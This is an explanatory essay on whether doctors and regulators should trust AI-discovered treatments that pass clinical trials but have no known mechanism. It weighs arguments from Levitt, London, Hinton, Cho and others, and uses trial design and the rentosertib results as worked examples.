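# Should we trust AI-discovered treatments that work but that nobody can explain?

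## What does "it works, so trust it" claim, and what is the black box?

Doctors prescribe many medicines whose workings nobody fully understands. Before a new medicine reaches the market, its maker has to show in clinical trials, which are experiments on people, that it helps and that its harms are tolerable, but does not have to show why it helps. This matters more now that artificial intelligence (AI) systems propose drugs, because the most powerful of them are black boxes, meaning that people can observe what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow the steps between. If a treatment proposed by such a system passes its trials, should patients and doctors trust it?

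Two well-known scientists discussed this question at the 2026 World Laureates Forum, a gathering of prize-winning researchers that ended in Shanghai on 1 November, according to China Daily's *WLF meet ends with new science body plan* (2026). In People's Daily Online's *When AI predicts what works, but not why* (2026), Michael Levitt, a 2013 Nobel laureate who has spent his career modelling biological molecules on computers, answers critics of opaque AI by saying that "biology is working with black boxes all the time". Levitt thinks a cell is as complicated as Shanghai. Scientists also cannot trace every step by which familiar painkillers work. Levitt cares whether researchers have tested a prediction against reliable data and whether others can reproduce the finding.

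A reporter paraphrased Daniela Rhodes, who spent decades working out the structures of biological molecules at a Cambridge laboratory, as stressing that a promising prediction is not an established scientific fact. She said of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, "it's still a prediction—it's not the absolute truth". Rhodes had seen how long it can take to establish a structure. She grew the first crystals of the nucleosome core, which helps to package DNA, in 1976, and researchers then needed 21 years to determine where its atoms sit.

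Rhodes and Levitt disagree less than they seem to. Rhodes agreed that medicine has often found what works before finding out why, and gave Chinese herbal medicine as an example. Levitt expects computer models of "virtual patients" to help screen drugs within a decade, but does not believe they can replace trials. Both think every drug must go through trials, whether a chemist or a machine designed it. Since neither defended trusting an AI's recommendation on its own, the claim to examine is that we should trust the trial results, and that the AI's reasoning no longer matters once we have them.

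### The argument in premises

Put plainly, the argument runs like this:

1. Randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, measure benefit and harm directly.
2. Medicine already accepts treatments that nobody can explain.
3. AI will find many more of them.
4. Therefore doctors and regulators should adopt such treatments once they pass their trials, without waiting for an explanation.

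The claim that medicine already uses unexplained treatments is the easiest to check. A labelling rule for older drugs in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the label to say so if nobody knows a drug's mode of action. Regulators evidently expect some unexplained drugs to be on sale. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist who helped to build an AI system for reading mammograms, calls the black box problem "a myth", partly because there are methods for interpreting such systems and partly because clinicians already use plenty of technology that they do not understand. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a radiologist may not understand the physics of a scanner, but a physicist does and can say when it will fail. There may be no such person for a large neural network.

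The forecast that AI will find many more unexplained treatments is less certain. In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, Greka (2026) expects AI to transform the discovery of treatments by removing what she sees as the main constraint, the difficulty of identifying targets. A target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug is designed to act on. But Greka's programme looks for disease mechanisms that many conditions share, so if it succeeds, AI will deliver treatments along with much of their explanation.

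Others describe a way to find treatments without explaining why they work. The blog Nintil suggests that, in theory, a model needs only enough examples of healthy states, diseased states and perturbations (interventions that change a cell). From these it could learn which interventions turn diseased cells into healthy ones, without anyone learning why. The blog stresses "in theory", noting that industry veterans have sat through many years of hype. Naef and Bronstein (2026) see biomedicine moving from models built on first principles to black-box deep learning, and argue that laboratories will come to produce data for machines to use. Cho, in *Drug Discovery may be in the Cold War Era*, questions the older approach, in which scientists work out a precise mechanism before looking for a solution. That approach worked so well in physics that it is easy to assume no other will work.

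Counts of AI use do not show which route is ahead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has received more than 500 drug submissions with an AI component since 2016, but DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026) points out that the component may be a dose calculation or a step in quality control, so the total is not a count of drugs invented by AI.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that an explanation would add nothing worth waiting for once the trial results are in. Someone could accept the premises and reject this assumption, perhaps because trials can miss rare or late harms, or because they want science to provide understanding as well as cures. Most of the serious disagreement is about this assumption.

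### From target to approval

A drug usually begins with biologists who identify a target. Chemists, or now AI systems, then design a molecule to act on it, and trials in people follow; 季 (2026), in *诺奖得主迈克尔·莱维特：AI将应用于药物研发的每一个环节*, sets out this sequence while reporting another of Levitt's appearances. Some drugs take a different road, phenotypic screening, in which researchers test compounds for a useful effect on cells or animals without choosing a target first. Either way, before the first human dose, the developer sends the FDA its animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information and a plan for the study. The agency has 30 days to let the trial begin or to put it on hold. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for the public, describes what comes next:

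| Stage | Participants | Length | What it tests | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Tolerable dose and acute side effects | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of benefit, further side effects | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a specific population; supplies most of the safety data | About 25–30% |
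| Phase 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Safety once the drug is on the market | |

Multiplying the shares shows that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3, although nearly all that enter looked promising to somebody. Levitt says, in the report by 季, that this is because science has good models of atoms and proteins but no good model of a patient, so a molecule that a computer proposes must still pass one level of real-world testing after another.

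Suppose a hospital gave a new heart drug to whoever wanted it and compared these patients with everybody else. The volunteers might be younger, richer or more desperate, and any of these could account for a difference in survival. If the hospital instead assigned the drug at random, the two groups in a large enough trial would be alike, on average, in age, severity of disease and whatever nobody thought to record. The argument rests mostly on this balance in unrecorded factors, because it means investigators can make a fair comparison without a theory of the disease.

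US regulations require a trial that can distinguish a drug's effect from other influences. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) lists the regulations' examples: spontaneous change in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. A comparison group accounts for spontaneous change because its members' illnesses also wax and wane. To limit the placebo effect and biased observation, researchers run the trial double-blind, which Emory Hope Clinic's *About Clinical Trials* defines as neither the patient nor the research team knowing which treatment each patient is getting.

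A substance with no effect can still pass a trial by luck. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) calculate that this will happen 250 times in 10,000 with one trial at the usual threshold, but only about 6 times in 10,000 if the substance must pass two (0.025 × 0.025). For decades, the FDA asked for two trials by default. Prasad and Makary, both senior FDA officials when they wrote, announced that the default would now be one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", which may include knowledge of how the drug acts. The agency may ask for more trials, however, if the mechanism of action, the chain of biological events that produces the effect, is "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific".

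The reasoning behind this is Bayesian. Suppose a trial passes 90% of drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. If 100 of 1,000 candidates work, 90 of them pass along with 22 or 23 ineffective ones, so about 80% of the drugs that pass actually work. If only 10 of the 1,000 work, 9 pass along with about 25 ineffective ones, so nearly three-quarters of the drugs that pass don't work. The trial is the same in both cases, but the candidates were less plausible beforehand in the second. A known mechanism can make a candidate more plausible. The FDA's revised draft guidance of June 2026 follows this logic. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, the usual threshold may be too lenient for a drug that was unlikely to work, while strong prior knowledge may justify a looser one. In its notice announcing the draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological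 Products*, the FDA cites advances in the understanding of biology as a reason for the change.

American practice therefore only partly fits the argument. A maker can get a treatment approved without explaining how it works, but an explanation can replace some of the trial evidence, so a maker without one may have to pay for a second trial.

### Three kinds of opacity

People who argue about black boxes in medicine often mean different things by the term. It can refer to how a drug acts in the body, how an AI model came to propose the drug, or how an AI system reaches a decision about a particular patient. Levitt's remark about biology moves between these meanings without distinguishing them. The first is a natural opacity, which the Timmerman Report calls the "epistemic opacity of biology": researchers often understand too little about how the things they can easily measure relate to the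 things that matter to patients. The other two are properties of a man-made system, such as a neural network. A trial deals with each of the three differently, as three invented cases show.

*An obscure drug.* Suppose a company screens thousands of compounds on nerve cells and finds one that calms them. It prevents migraine in patients, but nobody can discover what it binds to. The company randomises 2,000 people to the tablet or a placebo and counts their attacks. Patients differ, and Rhodes told People's Daily Online that researchers have tested many drugs mainly on men within a limited range of ages. Such trials provide less evidence about everyone else. But every tablet contains the same molecule, so one set of trials can serve all future users, and each later patient adds to the record of the same substance.

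Sometimes the model that finds a drug is a black box, but the drug itself is well understood. Suppose a neural network ranks ten million molecules and puts one at the top as a treatment for kidney scarring, and nobody can say why. Chemists make the molecule, find that it blocks a well-known enzyme, and work out in detail how this slows the scarring. The trial tests the molecule, so the result would stand even if somebody deleted the network the next day. The trial does not test the network, whose next suggestion may be worthless and will need its own trials.

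Suppose a hospital installs an AI system that reads each patient's records and sets the dose of a blood thinner, and nobody can explain its decisions. Researchers can run a randomised trial here too, in which some doctors follow the system and others choose the dose themselves. If patients have fewer clots and bleeds when their doctors follow the system, then following it was better on average, in those hospitals and with that version of the software. But the next patient has her own mixture of age, kidney function and other medicines, and the system may give an output for her that it has never given before. A software update, or a change in how the laboratory reports its results, can shift even the average. One trial therefore can't settle the question as it can for a tablet, and the hospital has to keep checking.

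Some real treatments fall between these cases. According to DeepTech, Moderna and Merck announced in August 2026 that a cancer vaccine had met its main goal in a Phase 3 melanoma trial. The companies make the vaccine individually for each patient, with machine learning helping to design it. Because every patient may receive a different product, the trial could not test any single vaccine on hundreds of people, so it tested the method of designing and making the vaccines. For the next patient, this evidence is better than there would be for an untried drug, but less direct than the evidence for a tablet that thousands of people have taken.

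The same article warns against carrying evidence from one kind of task to another. Passing a medical examination shows that a model can handle a certain form of text, and predicting past diagnoses shows that it can reproduce patterns in old data. To find out whether a system helps doctors diagnose patients, researchers must follow new patients over time. Most of the medical AI now in use is of this last kind, meant to help doctors make decisions. DeepTech cites a 2025 count in *JAMA* which found that 723 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA were for radiology.

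### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

There are two broad ways to understand how an AI model reaches its output. One is to build an interpretable model, which is simple enough to follow from the start. For example, a hospital might use a score that gives a patient one point for being over 65, one for low blood pressure and two for confusion, and send patients with at least three points to intensive care. A doctor can add up the points on paper and see which items led to the decision. The other way is to leave the model opaque and apply a separate method afterwards to account for its output, which gives a post-hoc explanation. A program might shade the parts of an X-ray that seem to have influenced a diagnosis most, but this shading is an estimate of what the model did and can be wrong.

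Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish interpretability from explainability in a way that medicine could use. For them, interpretability concerns a model's structure and how it reaches its output, while explainability concerns whether anyone can connect what the model has learnt to existing scientific knowledge. A model can be interpretable without being explainable. We can see exactly how the points score arrived at three, but not why confused patients die. Similarly, a fully transparent model could propose a drug whose action in the body nobody understands.

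Opacity also comes in degrees. Gambhir and colleagues call AlphaFold extremely difficult to interpret, but its designers built in the biological knowledge that parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have correlated histories of mutation. The three physicists are stricter than Levitt about models that nobody can interpret or explain at all. They find the role of such models in science "questionable" and think they are better suited to be tools. A defender of "it works, so trust it" could accept this, since the doctor wanted a tool.

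Many current AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, which makes them look transparent. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* distinguishes two situations. On a hard problem, the system may need to write out the steps to reach the answer, in which case the text is part of the computation. On an easy one, such as an obvious abnormality in an X-ray, the system may write an explanation only because training gave it the habit, and that habit could disappear. A doctor reading both texts might not be able to tell which was which.

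People can't always explain their judgements either, according to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he gives the example of a handwritten number, which both people and networks can recognise without being able to explain how. Neural networks still need careful validation, which means comparing their outputs with real outcomes that were not used to build them. A doctor can make that comparison whether or not the system's explanation of its output is true.

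## What is the strongest case for using treatments nobody can explain?

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, published a careful defence of unexplained medicine in 2019. He was writing about AI systems that diagnose patients and recommend treatments, which some doctors and ethicists wanted to keep out of hospitals unless the systems could justify their advice. London answered that doctors already rely on drugs nobody can explain. His argument applies even more directly to a drug discovered by AI, because it no longer depends on an analogy between drugs and software.

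### Medicine and bridges

People have expected experts to explain themselves since ancient Greece. In one of Aristotle's examples, one man has learnt from experience that chicken keeps people healthy, but he cannot say why. Another knows that lean meat is healthy, but not which meats are lean. A master of medicine knows both, and prescribes chicken because it is lean. Yet Aristotle also noticed that people with only experience often get better results than people with only theory, and London builds on this observation.

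Bridge engineers come close to Aristotle's ideal. They know how the site, the materials and the traffic affect a bridge, and can calculate whether a design will stand before anyone builds it. If the town council asks why a pier has to go in the middle of the river, the engineers can explain, and the council can ask another engineer to check. London accepts that such explanations are a good reason for trust, but thinks it is a mistake to expect them from medicine, where researchers often do not know what causes a disease or how a treatment relieves it.

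London's main examples are old, familiar drugs. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes London as saying that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain "for nearly a century without understanding the mechanism". Lithium has steadied patients' moods for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Others make the same point with paracetamol (acetaminophen or Tylenol in the US). In *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo quotes a *Lancet* article by Ghassemi and colleagues, who observe that scientists still have competing explanations of how paracetamol works, but that many randomised trials have shown it to be safe and effective. Ghassemi and colleagues want AI systems to earn trust in the same way.

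London then makes the bolder claim that trial findings are often better founded than the theories meant to explain them. A trial only has to establish that the treatment caused the difference between two groups. A theory has to explain how the drug affects a molecule, how the molecule affects the cell, and so on up to the patient, and any of these links can be wrong. If a theory had five links, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole chain would have only a 59% chance of being right (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

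Like Hinton, London points out that doctors' own judgement is opaque. When a patient is older or sicker than anyone in the trials, the doctor adjusts the treatment by experience, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust it differently. London compares this to a neural network in the doctor's head. Researchers can at least run an artificial network on thousands of old records and count its mistakes.

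So careful testing should come before explanation, and London calls a general preference for simple models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice". Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, classes London as an "outcome reliabilist", someone who judges a tool by how reliably it produces good results and places the safeguards outside the tool. These safeguards are demanding. Hospitals should use an AI system only for tasks on which researchers have validated it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test it on data from varied settings and find out where it fails. Before hospitals adopt it, researchers should compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, which follows new patients forward in time, and measure outcomes that matter to patients. After adoption, someone has to keep auditing it.

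### Theories that harmed patients

For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, chest muscle and nearby lymph nodes. Their reasoning was easy to follow. They thought that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials comparing the operation with less aggressive treatment later showed that this theory was false. Many women had gone through a disfiguring operation when a smaller one would have worked as well.

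High-dose chemotherapy for advanced breast cancer came from a similar theory, that if an ordinary dose kills part of a tumour, a much larger one should kill more. The larger dose also destroys the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, so doctors removed some of the patient's marrow beforehand and put it back afterwards. London counts this among the treatments that hurt patients and used up scarce resources because doctors believed a plausible explanation of how they worked.

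In the third case, researchers ran the trial before the treatment became routine. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, they gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and of a form of vitamin A. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing more cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

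These cases are good evidence that an explanation can't replace a trial, but weaker evidence that an explanation adds nothing once the trial is over. Radical mastectomy and the marrow transplants spread with a theory behind them but no adequate trial. An unexplained AI-discovered drug that had passed Phase 3 would have an adequate trial but no theory, and none of London's three cases is like that.

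CARET is also a problem for some AI enthusiasts. Part of the case for beta-carotene was that people who ate more of it, mostly in fruit and vegetables, got less lung cancer. A program trained to find patterns in health records might well have recommended the supplement, because the correlation was real even though the pills did harm.

A model that people can understand may also do harm if nobody has tested it. Mayo recalls a scandal at Duke University over a model, associated with the researcher Anil Potti, that was meant to predict which chemotherapy would suit breast cancer patients. The hospital used its predictions before anyone had validated them, and according to Mayo, the researchers had left out data that did not fit. Mayo doubts that the model was a black box in the AI sense. The case supports London's point, since proper validation would have exposed the model.

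### Is lithium a good precedent?

The fact that doctors already use treatments they can't explain doesn't justify the practice, and may be a weakness of medicine. Doctors also used to bleed their patients. But London is asking what to do while an explanation is missing. If doctors had waited for one before prescribing lithium, they would have withheld it for fifty years from people it helps. This is a reason to use a treatment before anyone understands it, but it doesn't show that the mechanism will never matter or that we should stop trying to understand it.

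Lithium also has a history that a new drug lacks. It is one simple substance that doctors have watched patients take for decades. They have learnt to test patients' blood, because the effective dose is close to the poisonous one, and to check the kidneys and thyroid, which lithium can damage. Experience has given them much of the practical guidance that a theory might have given them sooner. On the day of its approval, an AI-discovered drug may have been tested on only a few thousand patients, most of whom took it for a year or two, so the fair comparison is with lithium when it was new. The continued auditing that London demands would eventually produce the missing record, but the first patients would have to take the drug without it.

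Other critics reject the analogy between drugs and AI systems. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) calls it misguided because medicine already demands different levels of understanding for different tools. Anyone can swallow a tablet, for example, but only specialists may operate an X-ray machine. If that is right, it weakens London's case for opaque diagnostic software but not the case for opaque drugs, since a tablet demands about as little understanding as any tool does.

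Grote's objection has the same effect. A drug's trial results usually carry over to new hospitals better than an AI model's do, although philosophers dispute how far even a drug's results can be extended. Grote's example is a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. London's conditions partly answer this objection, because they require developers to look for such limits and hospitals to recheck accuracy when circumstances change, but Grote doubts that audits can catch every problem.

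An intensive-care doctor quoted in *Building a house without foundations*, an interview study covering 24 countries, expects everybody to be happy while the black box works, but expects trouble when it stops working or "once people use the back box for unintended cases". London's restriction to validated tasks addresses the second worry, at least in principle. Another doctor in the study notes that anaesthetists already use monitors whose algorithms are patented secrets. The monitor gives them a number, but a skilled anaesthetist can also look at the raw brain-wave recording. Doctors who rely on a black box often have an independent way to notice when it goes wrong, and removing that check would make the box more dangerous.

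The charge of lethal prejudice can also apply to a preference for black boxes. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* argues that a system's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output. Suppose a black box is right 95% of the time, but doctors override a third of its correct warnings because they can't see the reasons for them. A simpler model that is right 90% of the time, and that doctors trust, might save more lives, in which case choosing the more accurate black box would kill people. This is a good objection to choosing systems by their accuracy on old data. It has less force against London, whose prospective trials would measure what happens to patients when real doctors use the system, including when they ignore its warnings.

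*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* raises an objection that no trial can answer. It accepts that the examples of aspirin and lithium may justify relying on an opaque system if cures are all that count. But medicine also involves relations between people, and a patient who asks why she is getting one treatment and not another deserves a reason. A black box's deliberations arguably can't be reasons, because nobody can follow or evaluate them. Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, lists a related worry that opacity makes it harder to say who is responsible when a patient is harmed.

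Both concerns apply much more to a program's advice about one patient than to a drug. A doctor prescribing an unexplained migraine tablet can say how many people in the trial had fewer attacks, what side effects they reported and whether the participants resembled her patient. She can't say what the tablet does in the brain, but most patients who take paracetamol don't know what it does there either. If a program chooses the tablet in a way nobody can explain, she may not even be able to say why this patient should have it.

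### Hinton's surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton made the case on Twitter in 2020. Suppose you have cancer and can choose between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but can't explain how it works. Would you want the AI surgeon to be illegal? Hinton worked for both Google and the University of Toronto in those years, but he also had a personal interest in the subject. His first wife had died of ovarian cancer, and the university reported that he was facing the loss of his second wife to another cancer when he wrote about AI for a medical journal.

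Business Reporter's *When it comes to AI* describes an earlier version of this example, which was put to a vote at the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, sponsored by the credit-scoring company FICO. The audience had to choose between a human surgeon who could explain everything but had a 15% chance of killing the patient, and a robot that could explain nothing and had a 2% chance of failure. All but one of the voters chose the robot.

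Put like that, the choice is easy, because the question supplies the one fact that is hardest to get. Mayo, answering a version with Hinton's percentages, asks where the success rates come from. Perhaps the most difficult patients go to the human. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Easy cases cured | Hard cases cured | All cases cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surgeon | 846 of 900 (94%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
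| Human surgeon | 380 of 400 (95%) | 420 of 600 (70%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

The human does better than the AI on easy cases and much better on hard ones, but the AI has the higher overall rate because most of its cases are easy. A patient who chose by the last column would make the wrong choice whether her tumour was an easy case or a hard one.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who campaigns for interpretable models, told Gulan about a similar case, in which a system seemed nearly perfect at predicting whether an embryo would implant in the womb. Its data turned out to include many cases so easy that nobody needed AI for them. In slides for a talk, Rudin writes that people who use a black box assume, among other things, that its reported accuracy "represents the population of interest."

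A randomised trial would solve the problem if it was big enough. If each surgeon operated on 50 people, with results of 90% and 80%, the 95% confidence interval would run from the AI being about 4 percentage points worse to 24 points better. With 500 patients each, it would narrow to between about 6 and 14 points better. Hinton is therefore assuming that somebody has run a large, fair comparison, and that neither the software nor the patients have changed much since.

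Advocates of medical AI disagree about whether to require evidence from trials. David Naylor, a physician and former president of the University of Toronto who worked with Hinton on two medical articles, complained of "the belief that we need randomized trials for everything". He was talking about diagnostic tests and predictive scores, which he thinks need careful validation but not randomized trials. London wants prospective trials before hospitals adopt such systems. London's position looks safer for any kind of surgeon, and without evidence of that quality Hinton's percentages are only hypothetical.

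Business Reporter raises another difficulty with the robot by asking why it has to be a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy requires sacrificing interpretability. When the data consist of meaningful items, such as age and blood pressure, simple models often do about as well as neural networks. The trade-off may be more real for other kinds of problems. Grote notes that nearly all the recent breakthroughs in medical AI come from deep learning, and choosing one molecule among millions is very different from analysing a table of patient records.

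Rudin's own proposal would allow Hinton's AI surgeon to operate. As Mayo quotes it, the proposal would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where "there exists an interpretable model with the same level of performance", and Hinton stipulates that the alternative to his surgeon is worse. Rudin also told AIhub that a black box can be good enough when people can check or correct its output afterwards. This exception fits an AI that proposes drugs far better than one that operates on people, because chemists can discard a proposed molecule at any stage of testing but nobody can undo an operation.

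### Translation without linguistics

London defends using unexplained treatments once somebody has found them. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind modern machine translation, argues that researchers should stop waiting for explanations when they search for new treatments. He has a commercial interest in the answer because he co-founded Prescient Design, a company that uses machine learning to design drugs. The drug maker Genentech bought the company in 2021.

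Early machine translation researchers thought they first had to understand language. Their programs identified the words of a sentence, worked out its grammar and then its meaning, and reversed these steps to produce a sentence in the other language. These systems never spread beyond narrow uses. In the late 1980s, a group at IBM instead treated a foreign sentence as a garbled version of an English one and looked for the most likely original. For each candidate, their program multiplied the probability that the English sentence would turn into the foreign one by the probability that anybody would write the English sentence in the first place. It could estimate the first from pairs of translated texts and the second from ordinary English. This method required no theory of how people understand language, and today's translation systems descend from it.

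Cho suspects that drug discovery is stuck at the earlier stage. Researchers try to explain a disease in detail before treating it, which may be harder than finding a treatment. Companies that use AI mostly speed up single steps of this process, much as developers of translation software once improved one component at a time. Cho would instead give a model all the data, including symptoms, patients' characteristics, the chemistry of drugs, the scientific literature and the results of treatment. Data from trials, and from accidents that resemble trials, such as a drug shortage in one region, would help to separate causes from coincidences. The model could then estimate what an untried drug would do for a new group of patients, and every result in one disease would improve the estimates for others.

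Engineers work with incomplete theories too, according to Cho. Aircraft makers can't calculate everything that happens to a plane in flight, so they combine simplified equations with simulations and experiments. This makes London's contrast between engineering and medicine less sharp. It also suggests a sensible middle course for medicine, which is to use all the theory available and rely on experiments where it falls short.

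Translation, however, had two advantages that medicine lacks. The first was an enormous supply of correct answers. The IBM group used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which human translators had already put into both English and French. For a disease that nobody can treat, there are no correct answers to learn from. A Phase 3 trial takes years and gives one answer about one drug for one disease.

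Errors in translation also do little harm. Cho writes that his mother will read his post through machine translation and will almost certainly get the main message. A mistranslated sentence may puzzle her for a moment, whereas a drug with the wrong effect can kill her, and the mistake may take years to show. Translation systems improved because people could see errors at once and try again the same afternoon.

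Cho admits that statistical systems need large amounts of data, pick up spurious correlations and can fail when conditions change, and describes the post as casual and naive. These weaknesses are serious in medicine, given what happened with beta-carotene. The most doubtful part of the proposal is that developers might "even skip some part of clinical trials" if the model's evidence is strong enough. London's conditions rule this out, because nobody would have validated the treatment in the patients who would take it. Skipping trial stages also undermines the simpler argument that a treatment deserves trust because it passed its trials. The rest of Cho's proposal does not depend on skipping them, since a company could let a model choose its candidates without any theory and still send every one through Phases 1, 2 and 3.

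### Data made for machines

If the shortage of data is the problem, laboratories may be able to produce more. In *Black-box data*, Naef and Bronstein (2026) argue that biologists have mostly collected data for people to read, and that people like small, clean datasets. Machines can tolerate a lot of noise but need many more examples. In one experiment they cite, a model learnt to recognise handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy even when there were 100 wrongly labelled examples for each correct one, as long as there were enough correct ones. On their argument, laboratories should accept less clear data in order to collect more of it, even if nobody can read the results without an algorithm.

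The Human Genome Project did something like this. One of its successful methods was to break the genome into millions of pieces, each too short to be much use alone, and have computers fit them together. More recently, a chemistry team tested 957 variants of a compound as unpurified mixtures, because purifying each one takes time, and found 22 that bound to their target protein. A simple algorithm learnt from those 22 and picked out 26 more that the test had missed.

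Bronstein and Naef both have ties to Proxima Bio and own shares in it. Naef co-founded the company, and their article describes its technology favourably. Bronstein also advises Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which appears in the article too. They declare these interests, and they are frank about the field's shortage of data. AlphaFold was trained on a public archive of protein structures that thousands of scientists had built over five decades, at a cost of perhaps $50 billion. Most of biology has nothing comparable. Of about 11,000 high-quality structures showing a protein bound to a small molecule, more than 45% come from ten protein families, because drug companies keep studying the same ones. Researchers also seldom publish failed experiments, so models are trained on few examples of what doesn't work.

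Black-box data may well help to find molecules, but it is less clear whether they can supply what Cho's plan needs, because nearly all of the examples concern molecules, cells or animals. In one, researchers exposed human liver cells to 1,085 compounds, stained and photographed them, and used the pictures to predict the compounds' toxicity. But they were mostly predicting the results of other laboratory tests. To learn which pictures go with liver failure in patients, a model needs records of patients whose livers failed, and faster laboratory testing won't produce those records. Naef and Bronstein accept a version of this point, writing that black-box methods will always need clean, readable data to test them, because nobody can check the reasoning and the methods can be judged only on their accuracy.

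They also reply to the fear that scientists will predict things they don't understand. They think understanding could come afterwards, if researchers examine a successful model to see what it has learnt. As an example, they cite a team that studied a model trained on patients' DNA and found that the length of DNA fragments circulating in the blood might be a marker for Alzheimer's disease. That finding could lead to a useful test, but it doesn't explain why the disease would change the fragments or what to do about it.

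## How have AI-discovered drugs done in clinical trials?

When London defended unexplained treatments in 2019, he used aspirin and lithium as examples because companies had tested hardly any AI-discovered drugs in people. Several have since gone through trials. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis tablet, is the closest to market, although it is debatable whether AI discovered it. Rentosertib, a lung drug, has a stronger claim to being AI-discovered but much less trial evidence. Two others failed, one because it didn't seem to work and one after patients died.

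### How AI found rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) gradually fills the lungs with scar tissue, and doctors don't know the cause. Half of untreated patients die within two to three years, according to Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Two approved drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the loss of lung function but don't restore it. Two chief executives of Insilico Medicine, the company developing rentosertib, co-wrote the paper, so it is the developer's own account.

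Insilico began with a program called PandaOmics, which ranks genes by how promising their proteins look as drug targets. It analyses molecular data from the lung tissue of IPF patients, examines how proteins interact, and searches scientific papers, grant applications and trial records for trends. The team restricted the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and filtered the results for fairly new targets that a small molecule could reach. A kinase called TNIK ranked first.

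Earlier research had connected TNIK with several signalling pathways that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target in IPF. A well-read biologist might have made the link to IPF too, but PandaOmics found it by combining more papers and data than anyone could read.

To validate the program, the team trained its models on data published before a certain date and checked whether they could predict which targets drug companies would pursue afterwards. This is a fair test of forecasting the industry's interest, but a program could pass it by learning which targets were becoming popular, and many targets that companies pursue never lead to a drug.

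A second program, Chemistry42, designed molecules to fit TNIK, whose shape researchers already knew from crystals. The molecules had to fit the pocket where the enzyme binds its fuel, ATP, and a neighbouring cavity that varies more between kinases, which would make the drug less likely to block other kinases. Chemists then made the most promising molecules. The early ones blocked TNIK at very low concentrations, but they dissolved poorly and liver preparations broke them down too fast. Further rounds of design and testing produced rentosertib about 18 months after the search for a target began. Insilico then ran a Phase 1 trial with 78 healthy people, who tolerated the drug well enough for trials to continue.

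### A small trial with an encouraging result

The next trial, a Phase 2a, enrolled 71 IPF patients at 22 sites in China. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, the investigators randomised 18 patients to 30 mg once a day, 18 to 30 mg twice a day, 18 to 60 mg once a day and 17 to a placebo. The double-blind trial lasted 12 weeks, and about half the patients were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone. Its main purpose was to assess safety, but the investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath.

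In the group taking 60 mg once a day, this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 mL). In the placebo group it fell by an average of 20.3 mL (95% confidence interval from a fall of 116.1 mL to a rise of 75.6 mL). The difference is about 119 mL, and a rough calculation from the two published intervals gives it a range from about 10 mL in favour of the placebo to 250 mL in favour of the drug. The drug probably helped, but a trial this small can't rule out that it did nothing. The 60 mg group also did best of the three dose groups, and the best result among several small groups is usually partly due to luck.

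The measurement is noisy. In two patients, readings at screening and at the start of treatment differed by more than 600 mL, five times the gap between the drug and the placebo. Insilico repeated its analysis without these patients. High-dose patients taking neither of the standard drugs gained even more, an average of 187.8 mL, but if they made up half of the high-dose group, that average covers nine people.

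The side effects are a clearer concern. Buntz (2025) reports in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction. Four of the seven were also taking nintedanib, which can harm the liver by itself, so it is hard to tell how much rentosertib contributed. Of the 18 patients on the highest dose, 12 (67%) completed the trial, compared with 88% of the placebo group.

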